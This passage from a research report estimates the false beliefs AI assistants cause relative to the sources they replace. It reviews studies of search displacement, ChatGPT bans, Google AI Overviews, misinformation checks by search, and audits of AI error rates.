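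Shi and colleagues used the same method on 1,008 households from October 2024 to July 2025. These households had averaged about 35 searches a week. In the first four weeks after adoption, they made roughly 9 more searches a week than expected from the comparison group's trend. By weeks 20 to 30, they made about 14 fewer, a drop of 39 percent.

The main source of bias is that households choose when to adopt an assistant. Someone who has just received a diagnosis may start using one and search more in the same week. The early rise could then hide some displacement, and the later fall could partly reflect the end of a busy period. Shi and colleagues accept that their adoption figures don't establish cause.

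Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT anonymously with 429 that used Google's Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, but the average change in ordinary searches was zero, give or take about 4 a week. Among households that had searched less than the median, searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36 percent.

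That last figure may overstate how much searching moved to ChatGPT. ChatGPT sessions in those households rose by only about 0.11 a week, so about 34 searches disappeared for each extra session. One conversation can replace several searches, and the new feature may have made existing conversations more useful, but it is hard to believe that ChatGPT replaced 34 searches for each extra session.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) dealt with the choice of timing differently in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*. They predicted adoption from each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and used only the predicted part of adoption to estimate its effects. This works if households with different browsing habits in 2021 would otherwise have changed in the same way. They found that browsing time fell most in categories such as search and news. Padilla and colleagues had found no effect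 on news sites, but the models of 2022 and 2023 mostly couldn't look up current events.

All three studies used data from computers, so they miss searches on phones. They also miss questions that would have gone to a doctor or a friend. If assistants replace many of those conversations, search makes up a smaller share of the sources users would have consulted than the logs suggest.

### Bans and abstinence experiments

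The most direct way to find out what users would consult without an assistant is to take it away. In spring 2023 Italians lost access to ChatGPT after the country's privacy regulator objected to its use of personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a large fall in output and attributes its short duration to users getting around the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that software developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. It explains that this is probably an underestimate, because people who kept access through virtual private networks still count as having lost it. If a fifth of them kept access, a true loss of 10 percent would appear as 8 percent. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

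The Italian studies therefore provide some evidence of ChatGPT's value to people who write code, but very little about the mix of sources they would use instead, because the studies measured what people produced, not what they consulted. Outages have similar problems, and they also usually end within hours, so many people just wait.

Researchers can study longer interruptions by paying people to stop using AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The people who abstained for two weeks interacted with more people in person, and the gap in daily social contact between the groups widened over time. People seem to need time to rebuild the habit of asking each other, so an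 afternoon's outage wouldn't show this effect.

In 7.7 percent of their written comments about their social lives, people in the 14-day group mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. This figure is not a reliable measure of the diversion ratio to friends and colleagues, because someone who asked a colleague ten questions a day counts the same as someone who asked once, and many people may have asked others for help without thinking to mention it. The surveys also didn't cover search engines, which probably took a large share of the questions.

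Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people and accepted only those willing to give up assistants for $40 a week. People with good alternatives will presumably give them up for less money, so the study probably leaves out many of those with the worst fallbacks. In the 14-day group, 86 percent finished the study, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, but about a fifth of those who finished the 14 days had used an assistant at some point during that time.

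### Replaced, combined and new questions

A fall in searches suggests that assistants have replaced some of them, but people also use assistants and search engines together. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 308 Americans and found that only about 8 percent of assistant users' browsing sessions included an assistant. Most of those sessions also included a search engine. In a larger panel, people who adopted assistants then visited more websites, and their searches rose for a short time. This rise can be consistent with the fall reported by Padilla and colleagues, since Shi and colleagues found both in the same households, with the fall coming months after the rise.

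Someone who uses both an assistant and a search engine in one session may be using them for different questions. Gholami and colleagues count a session as over only after 30 minutes of inactivity, and among the assistant users in their data, search-only sessions had a median length of almost two hours. In a session that long, someone could ask ChatGPT about grapefruit at the start and search for cheap flights at the end.

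What people say about combining sources can also be misleading. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes two interview studies of people who get news from AI. In one, all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a publisher. In the other, which had 53 participants, interviewees regarded chatbots as a supplement to reporting, not a substitute. But some people in the smaller study checked an answer's citations for names like CNN and trusted the answer without opening the links. They still felt they were relying on CNN, even though the AI's answer had replaced the article.

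The earlier sum should treat the two cases differently. If Dana asks the assistant and then reads the leaflet anyway, the assistant hasn't replaced the leaflet, so we should compare what she believes after both with what she would have believed after the leaflet alone. The assistant might make no difference, or it might make her doubt a correct warning.

Without an assistant, people would never have asked some questions at all. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea kept diaries through four working days without language models. Participants went back to search engines and found them laborious. Some asked other people, though one worried about seeming to bother others with easily searchable questions. Others accepted lower standards or dropped the task. One said that "not being able to know what comes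 into my mind straight away" mattered more than she had expected. Another had been putting things off until the study ended, which shows a bias in short withdrawal studies, since researchers can't tell a postponed question from an abandoned one without following up.

A sample of ten people is too small to show how common new questions are, but Blank and colleagues offer indirect evidence that there may be many. They found that households spent as much time on productive tasks online after adopting ChatGPT as before, including the time in ChatGPT, and they estimate that those tasks became 76 to 176 percent more efficient. If both findings are right, households now get roughly twice as much done in the same time, and some of the extra must be questions they would not have pursued before. However, the efficiency estimate comes from a model of how people divide their time, because browsing logs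 don't record what anyone accomplished.

The least certain part of the source mix is therefore the share of questions that users would not have looked up or asked anyone about, but the earlier comparison depended heavily on that share.

### AI summaries in the control group

Even a perfect estimate of the source mix goes out of date, because the sources change. Since 2024, for example, Google has placed short generated summaries called AI Overviews on many of its results pages, usually above the links. In the Pew Research Center study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found overviews on about 18 percent of the searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. Users clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in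 the overview about 1 percent of the time.

The Pew comparison is observational, and questions that produce overviews may be the ones people can settle without clicking. In a draft paper, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem with an experiment. Their browser extension secretly hid overviews from 374 people for two weeks and left them in place for 396 others. On searches that produced an overview, people averaged 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when it was hidden and 0.38 when they could see it, a 38 percent reduction. A later abstract by Agarwal (2026) puts the reduction at 39.8 percent. People made the same number of searches either way, and hardly anyone noticed the change. By early 2026, Google was producing overviews for about 42 percent of these people's searches, compared with 18 percent in the Pew study, though some of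 that difference may be because the sample consisted of fairly heavy web users.

This experiment comes closest in this literature to measuring a diversion ratio. When the overview was visible, 72 percent of these searches ended without a click on an ordinary result, compared with 54 percent when it was hidden. So the overview displaced a website in about a quarter of the searches that ended at the results page. In the other three quarters, people would not have clicked on a result anyway, and either found what they needed on the page or gave up.

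An experimenter who gives the control group Google is therefore giving many of them AI. This is the same problem as with the Italians who kept their access. In the earlier invented example, search produced 12.5 false beliefs per 100 questions and the assistant produced 8. If 42 percent of the control group's searches return an AI summary that misleads people as often as the assistant does, the control group will have 10.6 false beliefs per 100 questions. The assistant's advantage then shrinks from 4.5 to 2.6, even though the assistant and the old list of links each mislead people as often as before.

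Summaries may not behave like the assistant. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) examined 2.8 million search results and found that the AI results were less varied than traditional ones and linked to more low-credibility sources. If summaries mislead people more often than links or the assistant do, including them in the baseline will make the assistant look better than it would against links alone.

### What happens to the fallback sites

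Dana's fallback was an old health page. Someone has to pay for such a page or volunteer to maintain it, and both become less likely as it loses readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions after AI Overviews became standard in the United States but not yet in Europe. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5 percent relative to the others, or roughly 100 million a month. The effect on searches that displayed an overview is probably larger, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and many searches there had no overview.

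Assistants send even fewer readers to outside websites. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to one, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Commercial publishers report severe losses. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, and the company cut 21 percent of its staff. That period began before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't account for all of the drop in traffic.

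Some sites gain from AI search. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that it increased engagement on Reddit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that this is because AI Overviews cite Reddit unusually often, whereas it rarely ranks among the top ordinary results. These studies measure attention, not accuracy. A Wikipedia article doesn't become wrong because fewer people read it, although its errors may go uncorrected for longer.

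If the fallback sites get worse, assistants will look better in comparison without having improved. An abstinence experiment can't detect this, because a person who gives up assistants for two weeks returns to a web that everyone else's use of assistants has already changed. The experiment estimates what one person would gain or lose by stopping now, rather than what people would believe if assistants had never arrived.

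### Comparing each version with the one before

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing each new version of its assistant with the previous one, but it may then miss a series of small declines. Suppose the assistant starts at 8 false beliefs per 100 questions, and the developer accepts any version that adds no more than 0.5. Ten versions in a row could pass and together raise the rate to 13, above the search engine's 12.5.

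This can happen even if the developer isn't cynical, because small changes are hard to detect. Testers would need about 47,000 questions for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 8.5 per 100 at the usual significance level. They would need about 600 to detect the rise from 8 to 13, provided they could still test the original version.

Harm can also grow while every version improves. Suppose a later version is wrong 9 percent of the time instead of 10, so it produces 7.2 false beliefs per 100 questions. People now trust it with more of the questions they used to ask professionals, so the sources it replaces change from 50 searches and 20 consultations to 30 searches and 40 consultations. The new mix would have produced 5.35 false beliefs, compared with 7.05 for the old one. The assistant's net effect has therefore risen from 0.95 to 1.85 extra false beliefs,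 but a comparison with the previous version would show only the improvement. Raman and colleagues expect the most insidious risks from AI to come from cumulative effects of this general kind, in systems that operate in critical areas.

### Which search baseline to use

One remedy is to remove AI from the control group's search engine. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) disabled Google's AI features and blocked the main AI sites, though it acknowledges that students don't normally search this way. The comparison estimates the effect of using an assistant instead of a list of links. It doesn't recreate the web of 2022, since the links lead to today's pages. The restriction can also be hard to enforce. In a pilot for *The Decision to Verify*, participants given a version of the search engine DuckDuckGo without AI summaries abandoned it for Google. The researchers then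 sent people to Google's links-only tab, but they could still look at the summaries. Agarwal and Sen's method of hiding the summary on an otherwise normal page seems better, because people have no reason to go elsewhere.

If the control group uses search as it is, including AI-written summaries, the study estimates the effect of switching from today's search page to an assistant. That estimate will go out of date quickly, and a finding of "no difference from search" may only mean that both groups read similar machine-written text. Researchers who choose this control should record which searches produced a summary and what it said, so that later readers can tell what "search" meant in the study.

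To measure the total change AI has caused, researchers need a fixed historical reference, such as a set of questions with the search results of a given year saved in full. They can give some participants the saved pages and others today's assistant. The saved pages will gradually become unsuitable as medicines, laws and facts change, and the participants will have today's habits of trust. The reference also has to exist already, since nobody can go back and record how the public of 2022 responded to its search results.

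An experiment can include both of the first two controls. With the invented figures, links alone would give 12.5 false beliefs, today's search page 10.6 and the assistant 8. The summaries would then account for a reduction of 1.9, and switching from the search page to the assistant for a further 2.6. A company that reported only the 2.6 would be right about its product, but its readers would underestimate how much AI had changed what people believe.

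## Misplaced trust in search, experts and media before AI assistants

This report has so far assumed that people accept half of a search engine's errors and 80 percent of a professional's, but those rates were invented. The higher the real rates are, the more of people's misplaced trust in assistants may be trust they would otherwise have misplaced in older sources.

### Checking the news with a search engine

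Social media companies, charities and government agencies often advise people to look up a suspicious story before believing it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested that advice in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. The researchers picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality American outlets and sent them to a panel of professional fact-checkers, whose most common verdict counted as the truth. Participants judged whether each article was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The researchers encouraged some of them to search online first.

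In study 1, 3,006 people judged three articles each within 48 hours of publication. Encouraging people to search raised the probability of rating a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19 percent. This implies a rise from about 30 percent to about 36 percent. The same arithmetic gives the levels for studies 2 to 4.

| Study | Design | False articles rated true, without and with searching | Change for true articles |
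|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, new articles | 30% → 36% | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, new articles | 32% → 39% | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As study 2, with the same articles months later | 37% → 43% | +4.7 |
| 4 | As study 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 34% → 40% | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Separate groups, search required and recorded | up 10.7 points | +15 |

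In Study 2, 17.6 percent of the people who had rightly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false". Study 3 tested whether the problem was limited to recent news, since fact-checkers often need days or weeks to publish. Months later, searching still raised belief in the same articles by about as much.

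Aslett and colleagues explain this with data voids, which are topics on which a search engine finds little credible material, so unreliable pages fill the gap. Reputable outlets often ignore invented stories, and fact-checkers never get to most of them, while low-quality sites copy them from one another. Study 5 recorded the Google results people saw. When they looked up a false article, 38 percent got at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15 percent for a true one.

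Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77 percent returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. For one article that predicted an "engineered famine", 63 percent of searches containing both words returned unreliable results, while searches with "famine" but not "engineered" returned none. People with lower digital literacy, who most needed the check, were more likely to paste in the headline and so tended to get less reliable results.

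Searching raised belief in false articles among people for whom at least 10 percent of the results were unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The unreliable results may have caused the increase, but this doesn't prove it, because people chose their own search terms and those who got bad results may have differed in other ways.

In all five studies, searching also made people more likely to believe true articles from low-quality sources, by 8 to 23 points. Belief in true articles from mainstream outlets rose in the two studies with separate groups and didn't clearly change in the other three. In signal detection terms, searching seems to have lowered people's threshold for accepting an article more than it improved their discernment. In studies 2 to 4, belief in false articles rose by more points than belief in true ones.

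Searching may still do more good than harm. If only 5 percent of news is misinformation, as Acerbi, Altay and Mercier assumed, even study 2's figures imply about 2 extra true beliefs per 100 articles and fewer than 0.4 extra false ones. But people look up articles that seem suspicious, not a random sample, so the real balance is probably less favourable.

The fact-checkers agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed sides, the effects pointed the same way but were no longer significant in two of four studies. Unlike Dana, who would have gone to the search engine with a question, these participants had already read a falsehood when they searched.

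### Looking up health questions

In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* (Lau and Coiera, 2008), university students in Sydney answered health questions, such as whether a mosquito bite can transmit AIDS, then searched the web and answered again. After exclusions, there were 928 answers from 211 students. The share of correct answers rose from 61 to 82 percent, with 237 answers changing from wrong (or "don't know") to right and 44 from right to wrong. These counts match the paper's overall accuracy figures, but the counts of 161 and 47 in another table, which covers the 905 answers with confidence ratings, do not.

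Students also became more confident after searching, whether their answers were right or wrong. They were confident or very confident in 82 percent of their wrong answers after searching, compared with 55 percent before. The number of confident wrong answers still fell, from 199 to 137, because there were far fewer wrong answers overall. But those that remained were hard to change. When the researchers showed students how earlier participants had answered, students changed only 6 percent of their confident answers, compared with 34 percent of their unconfident ones.

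The students searched under good conditions, because the search engine covered only three respectable medical sources (PubMed, MedlinePlus and HealthInsite) and the researchers had checked that these contained the answers. The students' remaining errors probably came more from misreading or not finding the right page than from believing bad pages. The experiment also excluded "don't know" answers given after searching, which makes search look a bit more conclusive than it was.

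The benefit of searching the open web seems to depend on how much people already know. In *Consulting Dr. Google*, Siebenhaar and Alpers (2026) gave 243 German adults a description of a friend's symptoms and randomly assigned them to search the internet or rely on what they knew. For social phobia, which few people recognise, searchers answered 76 percent of questions about diagnosis and treatment correctly, compared with 58 percent in the control group. For depression, the figures were 82 and 81 percent. For grief, searchers scored 76 percent and the control group 82 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

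None of these experiments controlled what the search engine returned, but Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) did in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People’s Decisions*. They asked 60 students whether each of ten medical treatments was helpful, unhelpful or of inconclusive benefit. The students saw no search results for two of the treatments. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, of which either eight were correct and two incorrect, or the reverse.

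| What the students saw | Correct | Opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No search results | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly wrong results, top one wrong | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly wrong results, top one right | 23% | 35% |
| Mostly right results, top one wrong | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly right results, top one right | 70% | 6% |

Students who saw mostly wrong search results answered less accurately than students who saw no results, even though a correct result was always among the top three. For example, when asked whether cinnamon helps diabetes, half of the students without search results answered "unhelpful", which the study counted as correct, but none of those who saw mostly wrong results did.

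The last column roughly measures the wrong-answer acceptance rate, f. It averages 38 percent over the two bad pages, but 20 percent would have had the false belief without searching. If the bad results corrected none of those people, they persuaded 18 of the remaining 80, or a little over a fifth. Berger and colleagues' figure for wrong AI advice was similar, about 20 percent. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but these two figures give no reason to think people used to be much harder to mislead.

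Pogacar and colleagues didn't let students run further searches, which some would surely have done at home. When shown bad search results, students who said they knew the treatment well did somewhat better than the others, with 34 percent correct compared with 20 percent, but they were still no more accurate than students who had seen no results.

### Trust in the top result

Other experiments changed only the order of the results. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues secretly altered Google's results pages while students searched. Some students got the normal order, some got the top two results swapped, and some got the whole list reversed. On 36 of the swapped pages, independent judges considered the second result more relevant than the first. Students clicked only the first on 10 of these pages and only the second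 on 7. Students who got the reversed list looked further down it but clicked on less relevant results.

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, also found that students preferred links higher in the search results even when the descriptions were less relevant. This shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the finding by Joachims and colleagues, because the two papers share several authors and use the same three conditions. Joachims and colleagues also had usable eye-tracking records from only 16 people in the part of the study that altered the order of the results.

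*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) reports a larger shift among 30 science students in Dublin who used a simulated Google. The best result got 70 percent of first clicks when it was at the top, but only 10 percent when the list was reversed. The worst result, which was then at the top, got 41 percent. People may have read downwards and stopped at the first result that looked good enough, rather than trusted the ranking. The paper cites evidence that the same bias appears in plain text lists with no search engine involved.

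Later users may also have become more discriminating. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski) repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students. About half found and clicked the best result even when it was at the bottom of the page, and relevance now affected clicks more than position did. However, many of the students were studying library science or a related field, so they may have been harder to fool with a reversed list than most users.

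These studies measured clicks rather than beliefs, so none of them gives a value for f. Epstein and Robertson (2015) measured opinions in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*. In five experiments in the United States and India, with a total of 4,556 participants, rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more. In one experiment, the few people who noticed the bias shifted further than the rest.

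The percentage is easy to misread because it is the relative increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured side. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same measure for topics other than elections, with people who had no strong views on them. In its experiment on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 124 of 246 participants held the favoured opinion before searching and 155 did afterwards. That is an increase of 25 percent, but a net shift of fewer than 13 in every 100 participants. Neither opinion was a wrong answer, so the experiment measures persuasion, not how often people accept errors.

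Google began giving direct answers long before it had AI Overviews. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) reports an experiment that added an answer box above biased results. People clicked about a fifth fewer results when they saw the box, but most of the persuasion came from the list of links. The shift in votes was 44.1 percent with the links alone and 48.7 percent with the box added, which was not a significant increase.

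Trust in the top search result is often reasonable. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in Epstein's series, suggests that people learn this trust from simple questions, such as the capital of Kentucky, where the top result is almost always right, and then carry the habit over to questions such as which guitar brand is best. On this account, the habit is well calibrated for simple questions but becomes overtrust when applied to questions like the one about guitars. People might also bring the habit to an assistant, which would literally be displaced trust.

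### Advice from other people

Psychologists have studied trust in human advisers mainly with numerical estimates. A participant guesses, say, that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, learns that an adviser said 70,000, and may then revise the guess. The weight of advice is the distance moved divided by the distance available:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

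In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who settles on 50,000 has given the advice a weight of one third.

People usually stay closer to their own guess than to an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 37 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described in neutral terms, 32 percent when the adviser sounded poor and 48 percent when the adviser sounded good. If two people are about equally accurate and make independent errors, it is best to move halfway, so people who move only a third of the way are wasting some good advice. Psychologists call this advice discounting.

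*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two common explanations for why people discount advice. They stay anchored to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, the weight of advice was only 0.24 in the first study, and people discounted advice less when they became less sure of their own estimates. Discounting also persists with practice. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* got feedback after every trial and adjusted to better and worse advisers, but still missed an average of 13 percent in possible accuracy gains.

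The 0.37 average measures something different from the f for human advisers, so it shouldn't be put into the sum. It could mean that everyone moves about a third of the way toward the advice, or that 37 percent of people adopt the advice outright and the rest ignore it. It also mixes good advice with bad. Most importantly, the method requires participants to form their own estimate first, whereas Dana had no view about grapefruit juice to anchor to. The advice-taking studies may therefore be better evidence about second opinions than about the questions people ask because they have no idea of the answer.

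The meta-analysis does bear on deference to experts who are wrong. Of the features Bailey and colleagues examined, only information suggesting how good the adviser was independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice. Many patients have only a description of an adviser to judge by. Suppose a patient's own estimate of a dose is correct, and an adviser's is 30 milligrams too high. At the average weights in the meta-analysis, the patient's final estimate would be about 10 milligrams too high if the adviser seemed unreliable and about 14 if the adviser seemed good. The better reputation increases the error in this case, but it would help whenever the adviser was right.

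### The dispute over gullibility

Researchers disagree about how much of this is gullibility. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are fairly good at deciding whom and what to believe. They compare a claim with what they already think and consider whether the source is competent and means well. When these checks fail, people mostly end up rejecting true claims. The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume others are honest, usually without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious. Levine doesn't regard this as stupidity, because most of what people tell each other is honest and constant suspicion would be exhausting.

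Advice discounting is good evidence for Mercier's side. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018) notes that research on advice-taking finds a consistent bias towards existing opinions, while research on belief updating in general does not. It also points out that the opinions used in most advice-taking studies aren't advice in the ordinary sense, because nobody offered them to help. People may treat a stranger's guess from a database very differently from a pharmacist's warning, which deserves more attention.

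Aslett and colleagues' results can support either side. When participants did not search, about two thirds of their judgements of false articles were something other than "true", which suggests they were not especially gullible. But the researchers had asked them to judge whether the articles were true. In Levine's terms, that question is a reason for suspicion, so it switches off the default of believing that his theory describes. Someone scrolling casually through the same headlines might believe them more often. The same problem affects Pogacar and colleagues' experiment and probably most measurements of f, including those made with assistants.

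Checking a story by searching online can lead sensible people to false beliefs when the available material is bad. People who found several sites repeating a story had some reason to believe it more, since agreement between independent sources is evidence, but they didn't know that the sites had copied one another. More vigilance of the same kind wouldn't help.

If Mercier is right, f was fairly low for the older sources, at least for claims that clashed with what people already believed. A high f for assistants would then mostly reflect added credulity, though some of that might be welcome because people who used to reject good advice would now accept more of it. If Levine is right, f was already high wherever nothing prompted suspicion, so assistants had less room to raise it.

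On Levine's view, assistants could still make people more credulous by removing the cues that prompt doubt. Dana has reason to doubt a badly designed page covered in supplement advertisements, but loses that reason when an assistant repeats the page's claim in a tidy paragraph. Truth-default theory is also about lies, whereas the errors that matter here are mostly honest, so a mistaken pharmacist or assistant shows no signs of guilt for Dana to notice.

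The two views are more similar than they seem, because in both, people accept most of what they hear and become warier when given a reason. For the baseline, it is useful to know how often the older sources gave people such a reason when those sources were wrong. The experiments on search suggest that they often didn't.

### Values for the wrong-answer acceptance rate

| Older source | Nearest value for f | Main problem |
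|---|---|---|
| Popular false news, without searching | 0.30 to 0.37 | Participants knew they were judging truth |
| Popular false news, after searching | 0.36 to 0.43 | The article supplied the falsehood, and search results may have contradicted it |
| Medical search page with mostly wrong results | 0.35 to 0.41 | 60 students, and about 0.20 would have been wrong anyway |
| Errors in mainstream news | No direct figure | Participants could often recognise false articles by their source |
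| Doctors, pharmacists and other professionals | No direct figure | Weight of advice is not an acceptance rate |
| Friends and relatives | No direct figure | As for professionals |

The news figures come from Aslett and colleagues and the medical ones from Pogacar and colleagues. Both sets are close to the 30 percent that Acerbi, Altay and Mercier assumed for misinformation. The evidence on errors in mainstream news is indirect. Participants in the study by Aslett and colleagues rated 65 to 80 percent of true mainstream articles as true without searching. If a false report in a respected newspaper reads just like its true ones, f for that report could be about as high.

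The measured figures for search are somewhat lower than the invented 0.50. With an f of 0.40 and the other invented figures unchanged, search would produce 10 false beliefs per 100 questions instead of 12.5. The assistant would still produce fewer, at 8, but its advantage would shrink from 4.5 to 2. The gap in credulity would grow from 30 points to 40. This comparison depends on how often search results are wrong, which these experiments either fixed in advance or didn't measure.

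The missing figure for professionals has a limited effect on the result, because the professional supplies only one wrong answer per 100 questions in the earlier mix of sources. Whether people believe none or all of the professional's errors, that mix produces between 5 and 6 false beliefs, so the assistant adds between 2 and 3. The unasked questions could change the result far more.

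## How often assistants, search results, experts and news are wrong

The number of false beliefs a source produces depends on its error rate and on how readily people accept its errors. Error rates are easy to find but hard to use. Three teams published tests of Google's AI Overviews in 2026, and the summaries were wrong between 3 and 61 percent of the time, depending on what counted as an error.

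Oumi, a company that builds AI models, searched Google for the answers to more than 4,000 difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA collection. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split 7,583 overviews of trending searches into single claims and compared each claim with the pages the overview cited. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) submitted 3,611 health questions and used a language model to grade the overviews against physicians' checklists.

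| What counts as an error | Rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that a cited page contradicts | 2.7% of claims | Xu and colleagues |
| A wrong answer to the question | 9% of overviews | Oumi |
| A claim that the cited pages don't consistently support | 11% of claims | Xu and colleagues |
| A claim that physicians had named in advance as wrong or harmful | 22% of overviews, where physicians had named one | Agnoli and colleagues |
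| At least one claim without consistent support | 58% of overviews | Xu and colleagues |
| A wrong answer or any unsupported claim | 61% of overviews | Oumi |

The 11 percent error rate for claims and the 58 percent error rate for overviews come from the same data. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so even a low error rate per claim leaves many overviews with at least one error. If errors fell at random, about 78 percent of overviews would contain one. The actual figure is 58 percent because errors cluster in some overviews.

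An unsupported claim may also be true. Claims that no cited page mentioned made up 7 of the 11 percentage points. Xu and colleagues didn't check social media pages, and if those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some overviews also gave live weather figures that had changed by the time the researchers opened the source.

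Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions. The share of SimpleQA questions that the overviews answered correctly rose from 85 percent in October 2025 to 91 percent in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land. The model behind the overviews changed between those dates, and the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37 to 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. In the health study, physicians' scores for an overview were unrelated to how well the cited pages supported it. Poor support makes an answer harder to check, but Dana forms a false belief only if the claim itself is false.

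The measured error rate depends as much on the choice of questions as on the definition of an error. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's news. The best chatbot got 95.6 percent right. When the researchers added a small false detail to some questions, such as a wrong attribution, the scores of four leading models fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when chatbots had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

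### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers comparing an assistant with another source should ask both the same questions, because one topic can be far harder than another. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an audit of 11 chatbots, found that they repeated false claims about Taiwan 33 percent of the time in English and false claims about the West 15 percent of the time. If one team tested an assistant on Taiwan and another tested a newspaper on the West, the assistant could look twice as bad even if the two were equally reliable.

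The same people should also mark both sets of answers by the same rules, preferably without knowing which source an answer came from. They need to decide beforehand how to count cases where a source gives no answer. These are failures if the aim is to measure how helpful a source is, but they shouldn't count towards the error rate in the earlier sum, because Dana can't get a false belief about grapefruit from a page that never mentions it.

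An error rate describes everyday use only if the questions are a random sample of what people ask. Many audits have other aims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, includes leading and hostile prompts because they test chatbots where the stakes are highest, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses but show little about how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. The trending searches that Xu and colleagues used are closer to real use, but about half were about sport, and a list of trends leaves out questions that people ask at a steady rate all year, like Dana's.

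Researchers should also ask each question more than once. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that answers of yes, no or neither changed in up to 27 percent of cases within five minutes and up to 28 percent within a day. Since waiting a day made almost no difference, most of the changes were probably random rather than responses to new information. According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), ordinary search results vary less from one run to the next. An average over hundreds of questions can still be reliable despite this variation, but a screenshot of one bad answer is little evidence of how often an assistant gives it.

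The hardest decision is how to compare the accuracy of a list of links with that of a single answer. Suppose Dana searches for grapefruit juice, and the first link is wrong but the next two are right. The results page passes if one correct link is enough or if most of the first three must be correct, but it fails if only the first link counts.

How a study weights the links on a results page can reverse its result. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1 and compared the sites that AI overviews cited with those on the same results page. The overviews' sources scored higher than the average for the full page of ordinary results (0.73 against 0.62), but lower than the first link alone (0.74 against 0.78 on the same searches). People strongly prefer the top results, so giving more weight to higher links seems closer to what they read. The best weights would come from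 records of what people click on for the questions being studied.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

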